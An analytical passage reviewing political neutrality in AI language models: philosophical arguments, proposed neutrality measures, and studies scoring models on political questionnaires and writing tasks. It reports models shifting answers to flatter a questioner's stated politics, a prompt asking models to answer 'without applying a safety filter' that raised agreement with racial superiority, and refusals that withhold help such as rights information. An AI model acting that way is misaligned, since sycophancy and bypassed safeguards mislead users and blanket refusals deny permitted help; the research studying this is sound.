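Some people do not accept them. Rudisill borrows John Stuart Mill's example of a strict Calvinism in which obedience to God is the only human good. Such a believer might regard a both-sides reply on abortion as an invitation to sin. Patten answers that a state has no reason to be neutral towards outlooks that deny other people the chance to live by their own. That is consistent, but a developer then has to decide which parties the model should be neutral towards, and anyone left out can truthfully say that it is not neutral towards them.

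Iwasa supports the premise about the middle with a numerical example. Suppose that one citizen, A, wants −4 units of some good and another, B, wants 6. A state that supplies 1 unit is five units away from each. Now add a third citizen, C, who wants exactly 1. The same policy gives C exactly what C wants but is still five units away from A and B, and no number is equally far from all three. On abortion, C might be someone who would allow it until the twelfth week, so a model that recommends a twelve-week limit as a fair compromise has sided with C.

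Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by supplying something absurd, such as 1,000. This is 1,004 units from A, 994 from B and 999 from C, so the distances are almost equal in proportion, although the largest difference between them has grown from five units to ten. Nobody wants 1,000, and refusing to answer is roughly the same kind of solution.

This means that no verdict can be neutral in procedure or effect, because any verdict applies a contested answer and suits some people better than others. A verdict can still be neutral in aim, since a developer may recommend a compromise without wanting anyone to win. The argument also doesn't rule out neutral replies that give no verdict. Iwasa's state has to supply one number, but a model can list −4, 1 and 6 together. A milder form of the problem remains, because the developer has to decide how many positions to include and how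 much space to give each one.

Fisher and colleagues cite Iwasa for the claim that inaction favours the stronger side. The closest case in Iwasa's paper is Alan Montefiore's, which Iwasa takes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two quarrelling children each ask their father for support, and he knows that the older, stronger child will win whether he stays out or helps both equally. But Raz and Iwasa use the case to show that acting neutrally is not the same as acting fairly. The father can be neutral by staying out, though this is unfair to the younger child. If so, the case gives a reason not to be neutral, but does not show that neutrality is impossible.

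A better argument for impossibility is Raz's case of Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a commodity useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding it hinders that country, Uruguay has to start supplying it to be neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline for measuring help and hindrance, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what the warring parties could rationally expect from Uruguay. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can also vary with what the parties assume.

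Models have the same problem. When a model declines to discuss abortion, one could compare its user with someone who has no chatbot, someone who asked last year's model, or someone who heard both cases in full, and each comparison may show a different side gaining. Raz also separated narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which also covers what they would want anyway, such as food. A narrowly neutral model would balance what it writes about abortion, while a comprehensively neutral one would also have to compensate when one campaign has better programmers and so gets more out of the model's help with code. Together these arguments are serious objections to neutrality of effect, but not to neutrality of procedure or aim.

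The premise about verification concerns evidence, so a neutral default could exist even if nobody could prove that it was neutral. The premise also seems too strong, because courts routinely infer intentions from documents and conduct, and a company that trains a model leaves behind instructions to raters, drafts of its rules and test results. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a common way around hidden motives, which is to judge officials by the justifications they give in public. Consequences are harder to verify. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to one model or another and measure their opinions afterwards, but they cannot rerun ten years of public debate without chatbots. Neutrality of aim is therefore difficult to verify, and neutrality of long-run effect is close to impossible to verify. The premise hardly applies to neutrality of procedure, because anyone can send a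 model matched requests from opposing sides and compare the answers.

Bias in data and among raters is a practical problem whose importance depends on how large the bias is and how much of it developers can correct. If raters prefer one side's vocabulary, the model may break its developer's own rules and fail to be neutral in procedure or effect. The aim is still neutral unless somebody chose the data or the raters to tilt the output, which Fisher and colleagues say sometimes happens. But the argument from bias is about the current state of engineering. Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge, which is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible.

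They add that a language model produces its words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular answer. Whether this matters depends on whether one is judging the average or individual answers. If a model said yes to half the people who asked it the same question about abortion and no to the other half, its answers would be balanced overall, but each person would get a one-sided answer.

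### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up on neutrality. Following Raz, they argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree: "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". A model that gives supporters of legal abortion 210 words and opponents 190 is closer to equal treatment than one that gives them 350 and 50, even though neither is perfect.

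Raz rejected every principle of state neutrality because, as *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) notes, he thought that governments may promote good ways of living. Iwasa reads him as saying that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. This is compatible with the view that neutrality comes in degrees if degrees only make sense relative to a baseline. A reply that gives one side 210 words and the other 190 is nearly even by word count. In persuasive force, it could still be more lopsided than a reply that gives opponents only 50 words, if those 50 words contain an argument that most readers had never heard. So neutrality does come in degrees once somebody has fixed the parties, the questions and the standard, but a developer's claim to have become "more neutral" means little without them.

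Dai and Xiao draw some encouragement from research on fairness in automated prediction. Researchers have proved that three common measures of fairness cannot all hold across groups unless the predictions are perfect or the predicted outcome is equally common in each group. But when Bell and colleagues allowed small disparities in tests on 18 real datasets, they found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting measures at once. Dai and Xiao argue that developers should likewise keep using several measures of political neutrality, even where these conflict, because each captures something that some group cares about.

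This may not work as well for political neutrality. Two statisticians can compute the same error rates from the same records, but people disagree about what the sides of a political dispute are. Keeping every measure also doesn't tell a developer what to do when a change improves one and worsens another. Still, the fairness research shows that a proof that perfection is impossible can leave largely open how close one can get.

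### A model built to change nobody's mind

The most direct attempt at neutrality of effect would be a model with no influence on anyone's political beliefs. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that such a model would mislead its users. Building it seems feasible. Researchers would measure how people's voting intentions shifted after they talked to the model about politics, then train it until the shift was close to zero. But people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and this training would penalize both. It would reward the model for keeping a user from accepting sound evidence, whether by arguing back, hiding crucial information or lying.

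Stray compares this with a problem that AI safety researchers described in 2016. If designers penalize a robot for any change to its environment, hoping to prevent unwanted side effects, they also give it a reason to resist changes caused by nature or people.

The argument is most convincing where the evidence is lopsided. Suppose a large new study finds that abortion bans reduce the number of abortions much less than either side had assumed. An honest summary would shift some readers' views, and the model could prevent that only by leaving the study out, playing it down or adding something misleading on the other side. Where there is no such evidence, the model might avoid both influence and deception by saying little, since a refusal changes few minds and contains no lies. Aiming for equal influence instead of zero influence would not help much, because the model would still have to offset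 every finding that favoured one camp. Stray's argument therefore shows that a model without influence could not be relied on to report one-sided evidence, though not that it would deceive people in every conversation.

Stray also doubts that a developer can solve the problem by telling a model to stick to the facts. A reply can mislead without containing a false sentence, as the one about Tiananmen Square did by omission. It can also use unrepresentative examples or frame a fact misleadingly. Someone has to decide which facts matter, and facts about human affairs often depend on a point of view. Google Maps, for instance, shows some borders differently depending on the country the user is in. Stray proposes maximum equal approval, which relies on asking people from each side whether an answer represents their view fairly.

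### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of political neutrality. Refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency apply to single answers. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to a model's behaviour across many conversations, and diversity applies to all the models in use.

| Approximation | In symbols | In words |
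|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The answer is empty. |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y⋆) > k | The distance in meaning between the answer and a direct answer, y⋆, is greater than a chosen threshold, k. |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The answer consists of all m reasonable viewpoints. |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The answer has bias i and comes with a description of that bias, b(i). |
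| Uniform neutrality | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | The answer stays about the same when the background information changes from K to L. |
| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | A user with bias j gets a model with the same bias. |
| System transparency | Mᵢ together with B(i) | A model with bias i comes with a description of that bias, B(i). |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The answers of n different models vary by more than a chosen threshold, k. |

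Refusing to answer political questions treats everyone alike and is easy to understand. But it frustrates users and can do harm, for example when members of a minority ask what their rights are. A pattern of refusals can still be one-sided.

Avoiding a question gives the user slightly more than refusing to answer it. When asked what share of a budget should go to schools, a model might reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18. If it replies instead that the current share is 30%, some readers will take the figure as an endorsement. The definition of avoidance is also unclear. Fisher and colleagues use y⋆ for the answer that an avoiding model does not give, but they describe it in one place as a direct answer and in another as the answer that the user prefers. Under the second description, a model that told an opponent of abortion that abortion should be legal could count as avoiding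 the question.

Reasonable pluralism informs users best, but its long answers tire some readers. It also risks false balance, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints are "reasonable", a word Rawls deliberately left vague. The formula lists the viewpoints but sets no condition on their order, length or strength. A reply with 400 words in favour of legal abortion and one weak sentence against it would satisfy the formula.

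A small test that Fisher and colleagues ran on models available around the start of 2025 illustrates the risk of false balance. They turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of these questions and avoided another 17%. On 3,000 prompts about contested political opinions, where the researchers did want several viewpoints, GPT-4o gave them 99% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and when two people checked 15 from each dataset, agreement was only 75%, so small differences between the models mean little.

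The researchers used a flow chart to help decide which kind of answer was right. One step was to determine whether a question has several commonly debated answers. Gun control meets this test, but "Should we have slavery?" does not. Few people would object to either decision, but the whole difficulty of deciding which questions are contested lies in this step.

Output transparency and system transparency replace the goal of neutrality with disclosure of bias. A model could warn the user that its answer leans towards legal abortion, but this requires a way to measure the lean. Fisher and colleagues knew of no automatic classifier for political bias, and they warn that a model that analyses its own answers may amplify its biases. For whole models they suggest a "political nutrition label", with separate scales for economic and social issues and separate versions for different countries. If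 a government chose the scales, it might demand one that showed how strongly a model supports the current leader. Independent groups could choose them instead, but they have little money and no power to make developers comply. Disclosure also does not remove the bias, and a biased model can influence even people who know that it is biased.

Uniform neutrality is the opposite of reflective neutrality. It requires a model to tell users in liberal and conservative states the same thing about where to register to vote. Fisher and colleagues also apply it across topics, so that a model would express similar sentiments about Trump and Obama. Its main drawback is that it rules out personalized answers, such as advice on which candidate fits a user's priorities. It also doesn't ensure that an answer is balanced, because a model that told every user that abortion should be legal would satisfy it.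 OpenAI's rule against tailoring answers to a user's presumed politics is a form of uniform neutrality, so it needs a separate rule about balance.

Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought without judging it. Under it, opponents of abortion would get a model that opposes it, and supporters would get one that supports it. Users would probably like this, but they would meet fewer opposing views, and the developer would have to store a personal version of the model, or at least of its instructions, for each user. It is neutral only in the sense that the developer favours no user over another. It might count as neutral in its effect if it left people's opinions unchanged, but then it would share the main fault of the machine Stray describes.

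Neutrality through diversity means offering models with many different political slants, much as a newsstand sells papers of every slant. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win in open competition. They also say that most models leaned liberal when they were writing, so this kind of neutrality did not yet exist. It does little for people who use only one model, and people who use several may be confused by contradictory answers. It could also lead to more unsafe models that spread misinformation.

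The formula for diversity is a poor guide even to balance. Suppose ten models are scored from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If nine are at −1 and one is at 1, the variance is 0.36. If five are at −0.5 and five are at 0.5, the variance is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, only the lopsided set would count as diverse enough.

### Three forms of pluralism

An earlier paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views within one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Fisher and colleagues say this is closely related to reasonable pluralism, and it has the same drawbacks.

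A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective on request and represent it faithfully. Whoever gives the instruction chooses the perspective, whereas reflective neutrality matches the model to the user's existing bias, though a developer could use a steerable model to provide reflective neutrality. Steerability also does not constrain the model's default answers. A model could argue any side of the abortion debate very well when asked, yet give the same one-sided verdict to everyone who doesn't request a perspective.

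A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population thinks abortion should be legal, about 60% of the model's answers take that view and the rest give others. None of the eight approximations quite matches this. Diversity across models comes closest, but variance measures only how spread out opinions are, so a model could match the spread of a population's opinions while missing where most of them lie.

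This form of pluralism suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a voter with one question, who would get one opinion and no hint of the others. The developer also has to choose which population the model should represent, just as with a reply that reports majority opinion. But once the developer has chosen, anyone can check the result by asking the model the questions from an opinion poll many times and comparing its answers with that population's.

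## Political questionnaires given to models

The easiest way to look for a political lean in a model is to give it a political questionnaire written for people and score its answers. Researchers began doing this within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and many public claims that chatbots are left-wing are based on such tests.

### How answers become a position

The Political Compass is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree for each one, with no neutral option. The quiz then gives them two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

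The site does not publish its formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working backwards from the scores. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and a proposition about monopolies counts towards neither. Because fewer propositions count towards the economic score, each one affects it more. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for the social score, so a model that reverses three economic answers can move its economic score by more than three points.

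Germany's Wahl-O-Mat compares people with parties instead of placing them on axes. Before each major election, the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a list of statements, usually 38, and the parties state their positions on them. Voters answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skip the statement. According to the agency's scoring sheet, *Rechenmodell* (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, 2022), a voter and a party score 2 points for the same answer, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if one agrees and the other disagrees. Statements that the voter marks as important count double, and skipped ones don't count. The voter's match with a party is their score as a share of the available points.

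Here is an invented example with four statements and two parties. The last column shows what happens if the model answers "neutral" every time.

| Statement | Party A | Party B | Model | Points (A, B) | Points if always neutral (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a motorway speed limit | Agree | Neutral | Agree | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Keep early abortion legal | Agree | Disagree | Agree | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
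| Raise the minimum wage | Disagree | Neutral | Neutral | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Build nuclear power plants | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Total out of 8 | | | | 5, 3 | 4, 6 |

The model in the fourth column matches Party A at 62.5% and Party B at 37.5%. The always-neutral model matches A at 50% and B at 75%, although B wants to ban early abortion. The always-neutral model earns one point for each statement on which a party takes a firm position and two for each on which the party is neutral. If a party is neutral on k of n statements, the match is (n + k)/(2n), whichever side the party takes on the rest.

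Answering "neutral" to every statement favours parties that have no position on many issues. An animal-rights party with no policy on pensions or defence would score well, while a party with a firm view on everything would get exactly 50%, whether it was communist, centrist or nationalist. A model that skipped every statement would get no result. Researchers therefore have to decide whether "I don't take sides on political questions" counts as neutral or as a skip, and the choice can change which party ranks first.

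### What the tests have found

Early studies mostly agreed that models leaned left. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from voting-advice tools and found it pro-environmental and left-libertarian. According to *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Rozado (2024) placed most of 24 chat models left of centre on both economic and social questions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models with American survey respondents and found the leading models closer to educated liberals than to the general public.

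In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 Bundestag election to several open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and a version of DeepSeek's R1. They told each model to answer yes, neutral or no, without explanation. To get a single left–right score, they divided the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties according to how well the model matched each one. They then gave the parties values in their seating order and averaged these over the seats: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. For example, if seats are proportional to matches, a model that matches the first three parties at 70% and the other two at 40% scores about −0.16, or 16% to the left.

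Every model scored left of centre. The average score was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for the larger ones. Exler and colleagues conclude that political bias grows with size, but each group contained only a few models, and small models may score near zero because they give more neutral or random answers. Neutral answers pull every match towards 50%, which pulls the overall score towards zero, and random answers would have a similar effect. One model, S1, gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English.

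Debevc and colleagues offer some support for the duller explanation. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model took the test in 300 configurations that varied the language (14 in all), instructions, answer labels and option order. Reversing the order matters because a model that always picked the first option would otherwise score more than four points from the centre on the social axis, even though its answers didn't depend on the propositions.

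On average, the larger models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, while the smallest Gemma scored near the centre. Exactly half of the smallest Gemma's economic answers pointed left, as would be expected from random answering, compared with 71% for the largest Gemma. The smallest Gemma was apparently not responding to the content of the propositions, so its central score was not evidence of moderate views.

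Telling the largest Gemma to answer as a centrist mostly changed how strongly it agreed or disagreed. The share of "strongly" answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers were still left-leaning.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaces the quiz with role-play. In one of its 20 scenarios, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the model's character to sue. Crime falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction, and finally the police interrogate the character by mistake. At each of the four stages, the model gives its thoughts and chooses what to do. Three models, two of them among the eight tested, rate each answer on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority, and a formula turns the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

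Seven of the eight models scored clearly on the left, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 25 and Llama at about 39. Grok 4.1 scored on the right, but the paper gives its average as −7.8 in one place and −17.8 in another. The smaller figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pressure raised the firmness of the models' answers from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale but hardly changed their political scores from one stage to the next.

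The models' positions were less uniform than their scores suggest. GPT-5.4-mini supported a $25 minimum wage and Claude opposed it. All eight models supported letting speakers with "extreme views" give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

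### Forced and free answers

Most of these tests require the model to choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass and found that ten had pushed models to pick an option. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives chatbots the quiz every day. When a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the site repeats the question up to ten times. If it still refuses, the site uses the chatbot's most recent earlier answer.

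Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four options without insisting on a choice. Three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and the fourth picked one for a single proposition out of 62. Even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. The models argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused in only 6.

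The Political Compass test treats a reply that sets out both sides as invalid. This is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to judge a model's defaults, because such a reply is the one most likely to be neutral in procedure. Researchers can get a score only by forcing the model to choose an answer, which overrides the behaviour they wanted to measure. A forced answer may still reveal something about a model, much as a hypothetical question can reveal something about a civil servant who never discusses politics at work, but it does not show how the model treats people who ask it an ordinary question.

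The forced choices also did not reliably predict what the models wrote. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for blog posts and opinion pieces on the same propositions, this time requiring a clear stance. On roughly a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its writing. The reverse never happened. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from a left-leaning position to a right-leaning one.

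Part of what looks like ideology may therefore be a tendency to agree with any statement in the test. This matters on the social axis, where agreement moves the score in the same direction on 31 of the 43 propositions, according to the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues. One of their prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models first wrote out an answer, this prompt raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

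### Wording, language and the person asking

Small changes in wording can change a model's score substantially. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its position on the Political Compass moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. Even so, it stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under every version of the question.

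GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may be steadier. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to move a clearly left-wing model to the right. Language matters more when the question is about the countries that speak it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) put 24 mostly geopolitical questions to nine models and found that they tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. Asked about the dispute over the Aegean islands, a model might back Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish, and a score for economics and social values would not show this.

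Answers shifted most when researchers told the model who was asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Compass and on questions from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They took 500 of the questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans and compared each model's answers with those of real respondents.

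| How the question began | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view…" | 14–43% |

Five of the six models also moved to the right half of the Compass when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think the usual test already implies a particular kind of questioner. When they asked models to describe who had sent an unsigned question, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models predicted three-quarters of the time that this person wanted to hear the Democrats' answer.

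These predictions do not prove that guessing the questioner's politics causes the lean, since a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The introduction is also slightly ambiguous, because a model could take it as a request to answer as a conservative would. Still, the questioner had asked for the model's view, and the answers changed with the questioner's party. On either reading, these models do not meet the standard of uniform neutrality, which requires giving users with different politics about the same answer.

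### Where the zero comes from

Even if a model's score did not depend on how the questions were worded or who asked them, a score of −3 would show a departure from neutrality only if zero were neutral, and none of these tests comes with an argument that it is.

Exler and colleagues' scale puts the Greens at zero because they sit third of five parties in the chamber. On the Political Compass, zero depends on which propositions its makers chose and how they weighted them. Debevc and colleagues say the quiz has changed little since 2001 and see no reason to think its centre matches the average opinion of any public today. In 2020 the site placed both Biden and Trump in its authoritarian-right quarter, so its centre was clearly not halfway between America's two main parties.

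Some of the propositions aren't contested questions. One is about astrology. Another is about racial superiority, and rejecting it counts as a libertarian answer. A model that rejects racism therefore moves away from a score of zero, and can return to it only by giving authoritarian answers to other propositions.

PoliticsBench is unusual in having tested whether a score of zero on its scale is neutral. Khetan and Khetan gave the judges one left-wing answer, one right-wing answer and one they had written to be balanced. The balanced answer scored +15.5, which is on the left of the scale. The choice of traits helps to explain this, since "nuanced pragmatism" counts towards the left and "moral certainty" towards the right. An answer rated 18 out of 20 for nuance, 6 for certainty and 10 for everything else would score +11 without favouring any policy. Relative to the balanced answer, Claude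 is about 9 points to the left, and Grok, using the smaller of its two figures, is about 23 points to the right. One control answer is not enough to establish a new zero, but using it as the zero changes which model looks more biased.

Using the average voter as the reference point at least has a clear meaning, but it is open to the same objections as a reply that reports majority opinion. Exler and colleagues calculate that the Bundestag elected in 2025 sits 37% to the right on their scale, so a model could match it only by moving well to the right of every model they tested. After another election, that model might count as biased again even if its answers had not changed.

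### What agreement between tests can show

Defenders of questionnaires can accept much of this and reply that the tests keep giving the same result, which would be unlikely if they measured only noise. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Compass partly by noting that Rozado's results pointed the same way across different tests. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability*, Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) gave three questionnaires to 26 models, and 96.3% of the placements were in the libertarian-left quadrant. When they varied the wording, differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores.

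A different kind of test produced similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with those of real parties and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a negative bias against right-conservative parties. Lott defends the Compass on the more modest ground that its questions have not changed for decades, which allows comparisons over time. That is reasonable, since the test can show a change in a model's position even though its zero point is arbitrary.

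The agreement is good evidence that models lean left, but weaker evidence of how far. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that later work confirmed the leftward tendency but found that earlier tests had exaggerated it. The tests are also less independent than their number suggests. Most of them force a choice and look like surveys, so a model that responds to that format will make the same error on all of them. Törnberg and Schimmel found a left lean on all three of their questionnaires, but adding one sentence about the questioner reversed most of it.

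The most secure findings compare models with particular groups of people, which does not require defining a neutral point. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the 1,540 Pew questions that Törnberg and Schimmel used, and on 75–82% of the 293 most partisan ones. So these models tend to pick the answers that Democrats prefer when an unidentified person makes them choose from a list. This makes it harder to believe that the models have no lean at all, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Most people who ask a chatbot about abortion do not give it a list of options, and many want help with a speech, a summary or a letter.

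## What models write when given ordinary tasks

Researchers can find out which side a model tends to take in speeches or letters by asking it for many of them and counting how many take each side. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a set of such requests from real conversations. They took 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, selected those asking for help with writing about politics, and replaced the subject with a blank. For example, one user's request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue, with the misspelling kept. This produced 3,916 templates, which they combined with 212 issues.

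The researchers then had eight models from late 2024 write about 212 issues named in neutral terms, such as "capitalism". On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its texts. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of those its stance was for or against rather than balanced. Hardly anyone would object to some of these stances, since 25 of the issues were crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. But most of the issues were contested. The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and every model was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

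### Sweden's 2026 election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used the same method to examine what six models would write for Swedish voters, who elected a new parliament on 13 September 2026. They took 97 propositions from three online questionnaires that match voters with parties, like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and added ten of their own. Typical propositions are that Sweden should adopt the euro and that the state should introduce a meat tax. They also translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish, including ones for speeches, opinion pieces, press releases and social media captions.

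Each request had three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposition a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Each model therefore received 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 requests, for a total of 148,302, of which 98.7% produced a text. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into six groups: only for the proposition, mostly for it, balanced, mostly against it, only against it, and refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues say that a model has a "clear tendency" on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fall into one group.

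| Model | Neutrally worded issues with a clear tendency (of 107) | Tendency to balanced texts | Tendency to supportive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (the version in ChatGPT) | 84 | 77 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 43 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 59 | 9 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 22 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 11 | 38 |

The definition probably understates how one-sided some models were. If 45% of a model's texts on the meat tax argued only for it and another 45% argued mostly for it, the model would count as having no clear tendency, even though 90% of its texts supported the tax.

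No model wrote mostly against any proposition, even the ones on Sweden leaving NATO and on Sweden leaving the European Union. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. The neutral request in Bruinsma and colleagues' English example is for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a writer who takes that literally will argue for the euro. Requests of this kind test whether a model presents the other side unasked, which GPT usually did and Grok usually did not.

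### Supporting a proposition and leaning left or right

Bruinsma and colleagues call a text supportive if it agrees with the proposition as written, and they warn that this is not the same as leaning left or right. Some propositions come from the left and others from the right, so a model that supported them all would have no consistent politics.

To compare models, the researchers scored each text from +2 (only for) to −2 (only against), left out refusals, and averaged the scores for each issue. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only for it, 1 mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its score is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or about −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

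The other five models were largely going along with whatever the request proposed. Their position on the previous proposition looks progressive, but they also averaged +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which is a conservative demand. Grok scored +1.92 on repeal, so it was more conservative than the others on both propositions. A habit of agreeing cannot explain that, because the two propositions point in opposite political directions.

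Grok differed in the same way on migration and crime:

| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Foreign nationals should face immediate deportation even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Courts should be able to send children to prison | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| The state should ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

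The pattern is consistent enough to count as a lean relative to the other models. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects it with Elon Musk, who owns xAI and has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. The texts cannot show what xAI did to cause the lean.

The models usually argued for the side the user's request favored. When a request called the proposition a bad idea, 97% to 99% of each model's texts argued against it, and when a request called it a good idea, 83% to 93% argued for it. The labels record only which side a text takes, so a weak speech against the euro counts as much as a strong one.

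### Why most models landed near the middle

The questionnaires also contain the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposition. For each model and party, Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the gap between the model's score and the party's score over 97 issues. Here are the results for four of the parties, from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
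|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Every model was numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. The gaps were small, and after correcting for the many comparisons they had made, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between any model's distances to the parties. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

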